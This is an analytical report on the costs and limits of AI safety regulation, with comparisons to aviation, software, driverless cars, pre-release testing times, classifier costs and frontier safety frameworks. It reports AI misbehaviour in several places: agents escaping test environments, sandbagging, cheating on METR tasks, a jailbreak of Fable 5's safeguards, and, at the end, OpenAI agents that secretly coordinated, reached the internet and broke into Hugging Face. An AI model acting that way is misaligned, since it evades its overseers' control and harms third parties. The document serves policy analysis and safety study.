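Without a control group, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from rules. Jet engines became more reliable, radar and flight simulators improved, and airlines had their own reasons to avoid crashes, which frighten customers and destroy expensive aircraft. Traffic grew partly because the United States stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978 while keeping its safety rules. That at least shows that a government can lift economic controls on an industry and still regulate its safety.

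Passenger numbers can grow without innovation, and airliners today fly no faster than those of the 1960s. The certification of small aircraft became so expensive that in 2013 Congress ordered the regulator to simplify it. The new rules, which took effect in 2017, replaced many detailed design requirements with statements of what an aircraft must be able to do. Certification also failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the regulator had left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. The United States then grounded the model for 20 months, while other airliners kept flying.

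### Software releases

Software companies provide some of the best evidence that speed and reliability can go together, and they pursued both without a regulator requiring it. Since the 2010s, the DORA research group, now part of Google, has surveyed people who work in software about how often their teams release changes, how long a change takes to reach users, what share of releases cause a failure, and how quickly the team recovers.

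In DORA's 2019 report, the best-performing teams released changes several times a day, and between 0 and 15 percent of their releases failed. The worst released between once a month and once every six months, and 46 to 60 percent of their releases failed. One likely explanation is that frequent releases are small, so when one breaks the program, the team has fewer changes to check and can quickly undo the one responsible.

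In the same report, DORA found that teams needing approval from a manager or committee outside the team were 2.6 times as likely to be among the worst performers. It found no sign that such approvals reduced failures, and recommended automatic tests and review by colleagues instead. This supports critics who say some safety procedures cause delay without any benefit, but it also supports the claim that checks do not have to be slow.

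These surveys can't show that releasing faster makes software more reliable. Skilled engineers with good tools may be better at both speed and reliability. The respondents are volunteers who estimate their own teams' results, and those who are proud of their team may exaggerate all of them. DORA also grouped teams by the same measures on which it then compared them, so large differences between the groups were partly inevitable. Even so, the second-fastest group in the 2024 report had a higher failure rate (20 percent) than the next slower group (10 percent).

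A team with a lower failure rate can still have more failures in total if it releases more often. Suppose a fast team makes 500 releases a year, 5 percent of which fail, and takes an hour to fix each failure. It has 25 failures a year, which take 25 hours to fix. A slow team makes four releases a year, 40 percent of which fail, and takes a week to fix each failure. It averages 1.6 failures a year, which take about 270 hours to fix. The fast team does much less harm if harm grows with time, as when a shop's website is down, but much more if each failure does permanent damage immediately, as when a program leaks medical records.

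DORA's 2024 report linked greater use of AI with less reliable software releases. Its 2025 report linked AI use with faster delivery but still with lower reliability, which suggests that writing code faster does not make a team better at checking it.

### Driverless cars

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, may be the closest of these cases to AI agents, because its cars rely on machine learning and act without a person in control. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

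Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on how its crashes are compared with those of human drivers. Researchers have to estimate how many minor crashes human drivers leave unreported, and match the human data to the cities and roads where Waymo operates. The figures are also stronger evidence about injuries than about deaths. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Waymo had only recently driven about that far.

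Waymo expanded in stages. It began its first public driverless rides in one part of the Phoenix area in 2020 and did not open freeway rides to the public until November 2025. On 11 November 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a section closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. A week later, it was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

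This is risk management roughly as its supporters describe it. The failures happened on freeways, so the company and the state stopped freeway driving, and the rest of the service continued. But Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reported that one of the recalls had no fix yet.

California has also stopped a company's driverless service. In October 2023 a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The state suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding video of the crash. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the service in December 2024. Waymo kept growing, so strict treatment of one company did not stop the technology.

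Critics of regulation can also cite Waymo's figures. If its cars prevent most injuries, every month a city keeps them out, people suffer injuries that the cars would have prevented. So although the figures suggest that the staged rollout worked, a faster one might have been better. But nobody knew in 2020 how safe the cars would be, and a few early deaths could have set the whole industry back.

### What the cases have in common

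| Case | When did strict rules arrive? | What do they mainly specify? | How do failures usually appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | After rapid growth in the 1950s | Trials that show a drug is safe and works | As harm to some patients, sometimes after years |
| Nuclear power | After utilities had ordered many plants | Detailed designs and procedures | Rarely, but one accident can affect the whole industry |
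| Mobile apps | Ten years after the app stores opened | How companies may handle data | As misuse of data that people may never notice |
| Airlines | Before mass air travel | Both safety targets and methods | As many minor incidents and very few crashes |
| Software releases | No general rules | Each company decides | As many small faults that a team can undo |
| Driverless cars | While companies were still testing | Where and how cars may operate | As traffic violations and mostly minor crashes |

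In the three cases that critics cite, strict rules came after the industry had grown, while airlines and driverless cars had rules early. American airline companies asked for federal regulation in the 1920s because they thought passengers would not trust them without it. This could mean that early rules do less damage, since companies can design their products around them. But it could also be that airlines and Waymo are just the examples that survived. If early rules had stopped a technology before it grew, there would be no industry left to study and few people would cite it.

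AI developers already sell their products widely, so new rules would come late. But developers replace their models every few months, while a nuclear plant takes years to build and then runs for decades, so a new requirement can often apply to the next model without forcing anyone to rebuild the current one. The lesson from nuclear power is that regulators should announce requirements before developers begin an expensive training run, and avoid changing them partway through.

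Rules that set a goal let companies find cheaper ways to reach it, which is why the US Federal Aviation Administration rewrote its rules for small aircraft. Such rules only work if someone can measure whether a company has met the goal. Waymo, for example, can compare its crash rate per million miles with that of human drivers. No comparable record exists for the most serious dangers of AI, so regulators may have to require particular tests and safeguards even though they would rather set a target. Those requirements can become outdated quickly and need frequent revision.

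The FDA's experience shows that a government can shorten reviews considerably, without abolishing them, by paying for more reviewers, and the same should be true for AI. Deadlines are riskier, because the 30-day limit in the June 2026 executive order may leave important tests unfinished if the NSA has too few testers. DORA's findings suggest that reviewers should also have to show that their reviews catch problems, since an approval step that never changes a release only delays it.

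Confidential reporting of near misses should also work for AI. An AI company that catches an agent trying to break out of a test environment is in the same position as United Airlines in 1974, since a competitor's agent may soon do the same thing. Staged release and narrow restrictions also suit many AI products. If a customer service agent starts inventing refunds, its developer can remove its access to payments and let it keep answering questions.

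AI differs from these technologies most in how much harm one failure can do. Airlines, software teams and Waymo learned from frequent failures that mostly stayed small, although thousands of people died in the accidents that aviation learned from. An aircraft crash happens in one place, but a faulty AI model can run in millions of copies at once, and nobody can withdraw the copies people have downloaded. Some people will also try to make AI fail, whereas natural hazards to aircraft, such as mountains, are not deliberate.

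A good safety record is also less reassuring for AI. An airliner that has flown safely for ten years is still nearly the same machine, so its record is good evidence about its next flight. But a new AI model may be able to do things its predecessor could not, so millions of harmless conversations with the old model are weak evidence that the new one can't break into a power company's computers.

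## What does safety work cost AI developers in time and money?

Safety work burdens AI developers in four ways. Tests can delay a release, filters use computing power and block some harmless requests, complying with laws takes up staff time, and safety training may make a model less useful. Developers publish figures for parts of this burden but no total.

### Time before release

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Someone who had tested GPT-4 before its 2023 release told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

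The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the periods that developers and outside testers had disclosed up to April 2026. An AI model did the research and the blogger only spot-checked it, but most entries quote the original documents. Six of them are:

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
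| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

(METR is a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, and SecureBio works on biological threats.)

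The periods didn't shrink steadily, and the list leaves out every model whose developer disclosed nothing. But Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that some testers were getting days instead of weeks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most of the gravest risks. Only GPT-5 came close. METR had access to it four weeks before the release and worked for three of them.

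Short tests leave gaps. Apollo Research, another outside tester, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it would have needed much longer to develop the experiments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that UK AISI had limited time with that model and could not complete its tests of how well people can monitor it when it works as an agent. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that too little time, access and information can make such tests less rigorous. So outside testing currently causes little delay, partly because developers don't allow enough time for it.

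Proper tests would take longer. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days later. A four-week test would lengthen that interval by 38 percent if work on the next model had to wait for it, and not at all if that work continued during the test.

Testing is limited by access and money as well as time. Axios reported that testers often share a single connection to a model and quickly reach its usage limits. Good tests are also becoming expensive. One testing company was asked for a harder hacking test based on unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each on the market where hackers trade them. At those prices, the flaws alone for a 50-flaw test would cost $2.5 million to $5 million.

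Even with good access, the results can be hard to interpret. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task at which GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model that summer, would succeed half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a person. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider either figure reliable.

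Some outside testing can't delay a release because it isn't tied to one. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR four weeks to assess the risks from AI agents the companies were using internally.

Government reviews have caused clearer delays. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 only to customers the government had cleared. Everyone else waited 13 days, until 9 July. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), government experts continued testing during that time, though a White House official insisted that OpenAI had never needed permission. Other developers may have to plan for similar waits. A law firm's briefing, Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security,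 Early Government Access* (2026), advised them to consider allowing up to 30 days for the voluntary government access in the June executive order.

Those 13 days delayed a product, but safeguards inside a laboratory can also delay research. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it widely, followed by a period of restricted use. It also paused any internal work with Astra models that did not meet its new safeguards. OpenAI does not disclose how much work stopped or for how long, which would show whether safety work slowed its research.

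### Computing power and blocked requests

Many developers use classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. Their computing cost has fallen quickly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, reported that its classifiers added 23.7 percent to the cost of running a model and raised the share of ordinary requests it refused by 0.38 percentage points. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* reported a version that added about 1 percent to computation and wrongly refused about 1 request in 2,000. Those classifiers covered a narrow set of dangerous topics, and broader ones block many more requests.

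Developers also use a lot of computing power to attack their own safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get round a model's safeguards on many subjects at once. A GPU-hour here is an hour's work by one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, or the equivalent. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the searches would cost about $1.4 million, or 1.4 percent of the $100 million training cost above which SB 1047 would have applied. For Astra, OpenAI reported 200,000 hours for one part of its automated attacks, not counting the computation that the attacking models used.

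Monitoring could cost more because it continues for as long as people use the model. OpenAI checks Astra's reasoning and actions for signs of misalignment whenever the model uses tools, with a few exceptions. OpenAI describes the computing cost as "significant" but gives no figure. The checks run while Astra works, so users don't have to wait for them.

Blocking requests can make a model less useful. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol refused 66 percent of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99 percent of safe ones. OpenAI's Astra was safer than Sol but somewhat less useful. In SecureBio's tests, it refused 83 percent of the prompts it was supposed to refuse and answered 95.3 percent of the harmless ones.

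The trade-off looks worse if very few users are dangerous. Suppose that 100 out of a million biology requests are harmful and that both models behave as they did in SecureBio's tests. Astra would refuse about 17 more harmful requests than Sol and about 37,000 more harmless ones, which is more than 2,000 harmless requests for each harmful one. This may still be worthwhile if answering one of the 17 would have helped someone make a biological weapon, but not if all 17 people could have found the same information in a library.

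### Does safety training make models less useful?

Safety work can make AI models more useful. In 2022, OpenAI researchers trained versions of GPT-3 on people's judgments of its answers, a method developers now use for safety as well as helpfulness. People preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The training also lowered scores on some standard language tests, a loss the researchers called an "alignment tax". They recovered most of it by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training material.

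A more obvious drawback of training a model to refuse dangerous requests is that it may refuse harmless ones too. In OpenAI's biology tests, Astra handled 99.8 percent of the most dangerous prompts safely, compared with 94.3 percent for Sol. It avoided needless refusals on 97.8 percent of harmless prompts, slightly worse than Sol's 98.9 percent but much better than the 91.7 percent of GPT-5.5, an earlier model. So developers can improve both measures between generations, even if they sometimes trade one for the other.

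The loss is much larger on work that both scientists and attackers do. One of OpenAI's tests has 60 questions about hard-to-find laboratory knowledge. Astra got 38 right, or 54 if refusals and deliberately incomplete answers count as correct. It therefore withheld full answers to 16 questions, which would frustrate a scientist with a legitimate reason to ask them.

In cybersecurity, Astra with its standard safeguards completed only 2.4 percent of tasks that involved writing code to demonstrate a software flaw. Security teams write such code to find out which flaws to fix first. For organisations in OpenAI's trusted access programme, the figure was 92 percent, so the safeguards kept most people from using a skill the model still had.

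There seems to be no good public estimate of how safety training affects a frontier model's general ability. Measuring the effect would require testing the same model on ordinary work with and without that training. Developers make versions without safeguards for their own tests, so they could publish the comparison.

### The cost of complying with laws

The European Commission estimated in 2021 what its proposed AI Act would cost companies that sell high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. For an average system costing €170,000, it expected a company to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on having the system checked, for a total of 5 to 9 percent of the system's cost.

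A company may also need a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. The study behind the Commission's estimate put the cost at €193,000 to €330,000 for setup and about €71,000 a year for maintenance. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that often criticises technology regulation, used these figures to argue that a small company with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. The study's researchers replied that many companies already had such procedures and would not have to pay for them again.

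Established makers of medical devices probably did have such procedures already, but a new company may not. Setting them up would cost a company with €2 million in annual revenue 10 to 17 percent of one year's revenue, and a company with €2 billion less than 0.02 percent. Nobody has compared these forecasts with the real costs, because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027. The forecasts also leave out the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which legislators added later.

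California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, place their main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so smaller firms have fewer obligations. California's fiscal analyses of SB 53 covered costs to state agencies, not to developers.

In 2025, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked several language models to estimate the work of complying with the RAISE Act. The estimates ranged from roughly 1,000 to 2,800 hours in the first year. At an assumed $200 an hour, the highest estimate comes to $560,000, or about 0.1 percent of the revenue of the smallest company subject to the act's main duties. This is weak evidence, because the estimates came from chatbots and were based on an earlier version of the bill. But even if the true cost were ten times the highest estimate, it would be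 about 1 percent of that company's revenue.

These figures fit Herbosch's view that narrow duties, such as documentation, don't have to cost much. He also wants to build these duties on existing law, which should help companies that already keep records for liability or discrimination cases. But the figures are little help in estimating the cost of laws that would make a company wait for approval, because three months of lost sales could cost far more than the paperwork.

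### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Several of these costs combined in the release of Anthropic's Mythos models. Early in training, Anthropic saw signs that Claude Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a 24-hour review of the model's alignment, the first the company had required before staff could use a model widely. The model passed, and staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026.

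Tests showed that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally, although its safety policy did not require this restriction. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than $100 million, because it sets its own usage prices.

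Anthropic wanted to release models of this class to everyone eventually, but wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built strong enough safeguards. In the month before the general release, it doubled the number of people working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, called the extra time for defenders "a reasonable trade-off".

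Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced the general release on 9 June, 63 days after the April decision. Both are the same new model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. In the other sessions, Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5, so the classifiers did not make it worse at other work.

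The effect on individual users varies widely around the average. Anthropic had blocked almost all biology requests, including everyday questions about symptoms and laboratory results. Fortune (2026) noted that some users had already complained that Anthropic's filters blocked harmless requests. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data from these models for 30 days to help detect attacks, which is a problem for companies that promise their own clients not to store data.

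Three days after the launch, the US government banned foreigners from using either model. Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that made the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the ban on 30 June and that access to Fable 5 returned the next day, after a 19-day interruption.

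By Anthropic's account, those 19 days brought little extra safety. The company found that eight other models, all less capable, could write the same exploit code. It trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts routine programming more often. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and it published the test results itself.

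On 7 August, Anthropic narrowed the biology filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests going to a weaker model by about 85 percent. The delays differed greatly from one group to another:

| Who waited | For what | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff | Wide internal use of Mythos Preview | 24 hours |
| General users | Any model of this class | 63 days from 7 April, plus 19 days without access in June |
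| People with everyday biology questions | Answers from Fable 5 instead of a weaker model | 122 days from 7 April |
| Professional biologists | Fable 5's help with research such as drug development | Still waiting on 7 August |

Releasing Fable 5 with a broad biology filter limited what biologists could do with it, but probably let other users, such as programmers, have it sooner. Anthropic estimated that waiting until the biology safeguards were more precise would have taken "weeks or months".

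The 63 days may overstate the delay that safety caused. Fable 5 was a newer model than Mythos Preview and cost 60 percent less to use, so Anthropic may have spent part of that time making it cheaper. Anthropic was also short of computing power and planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions after two weeks unless it had spare capacity. But staff had been using an early version since February, so without safety concerns, Anthropic might have released the model before April.

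There is little sign that the restrictions slowed Anthropic's own research. Its staff used Mythos Preview throughout, and the company had a cheaper successor ready within nine weeks. The restrictions held back outside researchers more. Anthropic's biologists could use Mythos 5 to design proteins while most university laboratories could not, so the restrictions may have slowed research in biology more than in AI.

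The main benefit was time for defenders. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, and its partners could start fixing them before criminals had a similar tool. Nobody knows how many attacks this prevented. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. These findings are stronger evidence for Anthropic's reason for caution than for the claimed benefit to defenders.

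Outsiders also tested Fable 5's safeguards. A bug bounty, which pays people to report weaknesses, produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. UK AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test, which suggests that a longer test might have had a less favourable result. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic made all of these results public.

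### Costs that are hard to count

Published figures leave out the work that people would have done instead. When Anthropic doubled its safeguards team, the staff who moved left other work, which the company hasn't described. The figures also leave out managers' time. Anthropic worked closely with at least five parts of the government for ten weeks that spring, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions about GPT-5.6. Projects that nobody starts are the hardest to count. If a small company gives up on a medical chatbot after reading the AI Act, it pays no compliance costs, so no survey of those costs will include the lost project.

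Other figures overstate the cost of safety by including work that a careful company would do anyway. OpenAI trains its models to ignore malicious instructions hidden in web pages and emails. This protects the public, but any business would also demand it before letting an agent read its email. Anthropic's filter against copying protects its sales as well as public safety. Large developers had published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them, so only part of the cost of those documents comes from the law.

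Measuring how much time and money a safeguard takes would require comparing a developer's actual schedule and spending with what they would have been without it. Only the developer could attempt this, and it might be tempted to overstate the result when arguing against a law and understate it when advertising how quickly it releases new models.

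## Are the risks of AI known well enough to be managed?

Some AI risks are known well enough to be managed. If a known risk is one that people can estimate and test a safeguard against, developers know a lot about fraud, less about biological weapons and very little about losing control of capable agents. The reply to the "go slow" criticism is therefore strongest for everyday harms such as fraud and weakest for loss of control, which worries many safety advocates most.

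### Three groups of risks

Fraud, wrong advice and leaks of private data happen often enough to measure. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and scams and fraud are one of its seven areas. A developer can measure wrong advice by asking a model questions with known answers. To measure leaks, it can plant invented telephone numbers in the training material and check whether the model repeats them. The figures will contain errors, since many fraud victims never complain, but they are good enough to show whether a safeguard helps.

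The risks of cyberattacks and biological misuse, both covered in Anthropic's report, are harder to estimate, although people broadly understand how the harm would happen. Criminals attacked computers long before AI, so analysts know the usual steps and targets, but they can't easily tell how many more attacks will succeed because of AI. Biological attacks have been so rare that analysts have almost no past rate to start from.

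Loss of control means that an AI system does something its developers don't want and can't stop or correct. Mild versions have occurred, such as agents leaving a test environment. Nobody has seen the extreme version, in which AI systems permanently escape human control, so any estimate of its probability must be based on argument rather than past cases.

The usual steps of risk management work to different degrees for each group:

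| Step | Fraud, wrong advice, privacy leaks | Cyberattack, biological misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the hazard | Yes, from complaints and tests | Mostly, with specialists' help | In outline |
| Estimate the risk | Yes | Very roughly | No |
| Compare it with a limit | Yes | Only if the limit allows for large errors | No |
| Reduce it | Yes | Yes, against methods that testers know | Partly, by isolating and watching agents |
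| Check the result | Yes, from later counts | Partly, because attackers adapt | Only for mild failures |

A risk can move between groups, because each well-documented cyberattack slightly improves the next estimate and a new AI ability can make an old estimate useless.

### Why the lessons of older industries may not carry over

Airlines became safe largely by learning from accidents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, give four reasons why this may not be enough for AI:

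- Some harms could be global or irreversible, which would leave no chance to learn from them.
- AI's abilities may improve quickly and unpredictably, before anyone has built adequate safeguards.
- AI systems might undermine risk management itself, by hiding dangerous abilities during tests (known as sandbagging) or by getting round restrictions.
- People expect AI to transform the world, which puts companies under strong pressure to choose speed over safety.

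Older industries share some of these problems. A nuclear accident can contaminate land for decades, and Boeing was under intense competitive pressure when it designed the 737 MAX. The most unusual problem is that AI might undermine its own tests, for example by behaving better when it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions during official tests, but only because engineers had programmed them to, and investigators could find the code. A developer can't simply read a model's program to find out whether it would do the same.

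### What developers have promised

Stelling and colleagues also examined the frontier safety frameworks of 12 companies. They wrote 65 criteria based on the proposal by Campos and colleagues, which borrows from aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover finding, analysing and reducing risks, and governing the whole process, with each of the four areas counting for a quarter of the total. A framework scores 0 percent on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100 percent if it meets the highest standard. Two researchers scored the frameworks and two more checked the scores.

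Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33 percent. Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would score 54 percent. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from companies not doing what others have already promised.

This combined score is 75 percent for governance but only 39 percent for analysing risks. Companies would close the governance gap by more quickly adopting the kinds of boards, audits and risk officers that banks and airlines already have. Closing the gap in risk analysis needs research, because the methods for estimating AI's gravest risks may not exist yet.

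Three of the gaps bear directly on whether the risks are known:

- Nine companies scored zero on looking for previously unknown risks, and none scored above 10 percent.
- None reached 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not state what probability of it was acceptable. A 1 in 100 chance each year and a 1 in a million chance would both be compatible with that definition.
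- The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6 percent. Companies mostly described research they intended to do.

The scores are based on documents, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. A company also gets credit for having a process even if the process is bad. Campos and Papadatos helped write both the proposal and the study that uses it as a standard. Their organisation, SaferAI, also helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. Rankings depend heavily on the criteria. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, while another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. Some of the documents are out of date; Anthropic, for example, replaced its framework in February 2026. The exact percentages therefore don't mean much, but anyone who reads the frameworks can check that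 the probabilities are missing.

### What nobody has worked out yet

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on each step of risk management and lists the problems that remain unsolved. By design, it offers no solutions. Some of the problems are failures to apply existing knowledge, such as how to keep auditors independent. Others are gaps in knowledge, and the most serious of these concern how much risk to tolerate, how to estimate it, and how to prove that safeguards work.

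Older industries usually define risk tolerances in terms of harm. British nuclear regulators, for example, treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. But the harm from a model that is good at hacking also depends on who can use it and how well their targets defend themselves. The model is much less dangerous if only 100 vetted security teams can use it than if it is on a public website, although its score on a hacking test is the same.

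Some developers compare the risk from their model with the risk from models already available, and call the difference "marginal risk". Ziosi and colleagues warn that this approach can let total risk climb without anyone noticing. Suppose each new model is 10 percent riskier than the one before it, and every developer considers a 10 percent increase acceptable. After ten releases, the risk is 2.6 times what it was at the start, even though every developer stayed within that limit.

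Estimates of AI risk suffer from a lack of data on rare disasters and from the limits of tests. A test may give a model weaker tools or less time than later users will, and small changes to a task's wording can alter the result. Even a good test measures only ability, so an analyst still has to work out how much harm that ability would cause.

Errors grow quickly when uncertain estimates are multiplied. In an invented example, an analyst estimates the yearly damage from AI-assisted attacks on hospitals by multiplying four figures: the number of criminal groups, the attacks each group makes, the share that succeed and the cost of each success. The best guess is $100 million, but if each figure could be three times too high or too low, the true answer could be anywhere from about $1.2 million to $8.1 billion. The errors will partly cancel if they are independent, but not if they all come from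 one mistaken assumption, such as that the criminals are unskilled.

Researchers are making progress in estimating the risks of AI. One group has built nine models of cyberattack risk. Each model breaks an attack into steps, estimates how often each step succeeds without AI, and then uses test results and other evidence to estimate what AI adds. Analysts have less to work with for loss of control, because it has no history without AI to use as a baseline. They can ask experts for estimates, but Ziosi and colleagues note that little research exists on how well this works for frontier AI, and that a single number can look more precise than it is.

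Proof that safeguards work is scarce for a similar reason. Many AI safeguards are only a few years old, and some have no sustained record of use. By comparison, engineers know how often a type of valve fails because factories have used thousands of them for decades. Stelling and colleagues found that no framework set a clear numerical standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of jailbreak attempts that may succeed. Without such a standard, a company that has a safeguard cannot show that it is good enough.

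### Could developers get used to warning signs?

People can mismanage even a known risk if they stop taking the warning signs seriously. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies are prone to this. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets after earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. Eventually, people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe. The night before Challenger's final launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. Managers overruled them, and all seven astronauts died.

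Barkett and colleagues describe four causes of this kind of drift: pressure to meet deadlines, false confidence from past success, information that never reaches the people who need it, and regulators who grow too close to the companies they oversee. They illustrate these causes with Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, and argue that all four are present in AI laboratories at once. If so, a company could complete every safety procedure and still have a disaster, because the people carrying them out would have come to expect good news.

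The historical evidence can't show how likely drift is to end in disaster, because all three cases are disasters. Suppose 100 organisations work under tight deadlines with long records of success, and three have terrible accidents. Someone who studied only those three would find the same conditions every time and might conclude that these conditions lead to catastrophe, although the other 97 avoided it. Barkett and colleagues accept that their cases show how drift happens and not how often it ends badly.

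Barkett and colleagues also concede that their evidence about AI may have an innocent explanation. Safety researchers have left laboratories, and companies have loosened their policies, but both could happen in organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. The researchers suggest checking what prompts the policy changes, since companies that respond to new safety findings are probably learning, while those that respond to a competitor's release are probably drifting. They leave that analysis to future work.

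Stelling and colleagues observe that xAI changed "would" to "may" in several commitments, and that Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it take competitors' risks into account. Neither company clearly explained its changes. They also note that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if necessary, but published its reasons at length. Those reasons may still be bad ones, and three companies are too few to establish a trend.

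### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The incidents of 2026 are a better test because developers have published detailed accounts of what went wrong. The main questions are whether the developers had foreseen the hazard, whether a known safeguard was missing, and whether the behaviour surprised them.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most serious case. In May, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another on an internal system, and some reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how much the agents were communicating and let testing resume after repairs. Within a week, agents looking for answers to a hacking test had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, 68 days after the first message.

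OpenAI had foreseen the general hazard. AI systems have been finding ways to cheat at their tasks for at least a decade. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) recalled that Altman and Amodei had each told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that they were committed to preventing AI from escaping human control. But OpenAI had not expected the way the agents organised themselves. They divided the work, took on one another's goals and sometimes abandoned their own tasks to help the group. OpenAI believes they did this because it had trained agents to work in teams.

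Several known safeguards were missing. OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of many models during training, but not in these tests. It also left out the instructions and controls it uses in its products. In a later experiment, these reduced the tendency to attack computer systems more than a hundredfold. The test also encouraged cheating. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent), but these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents would have had less reason to look for answers elsewhere if they could have stopped and reported that a task was impossible.

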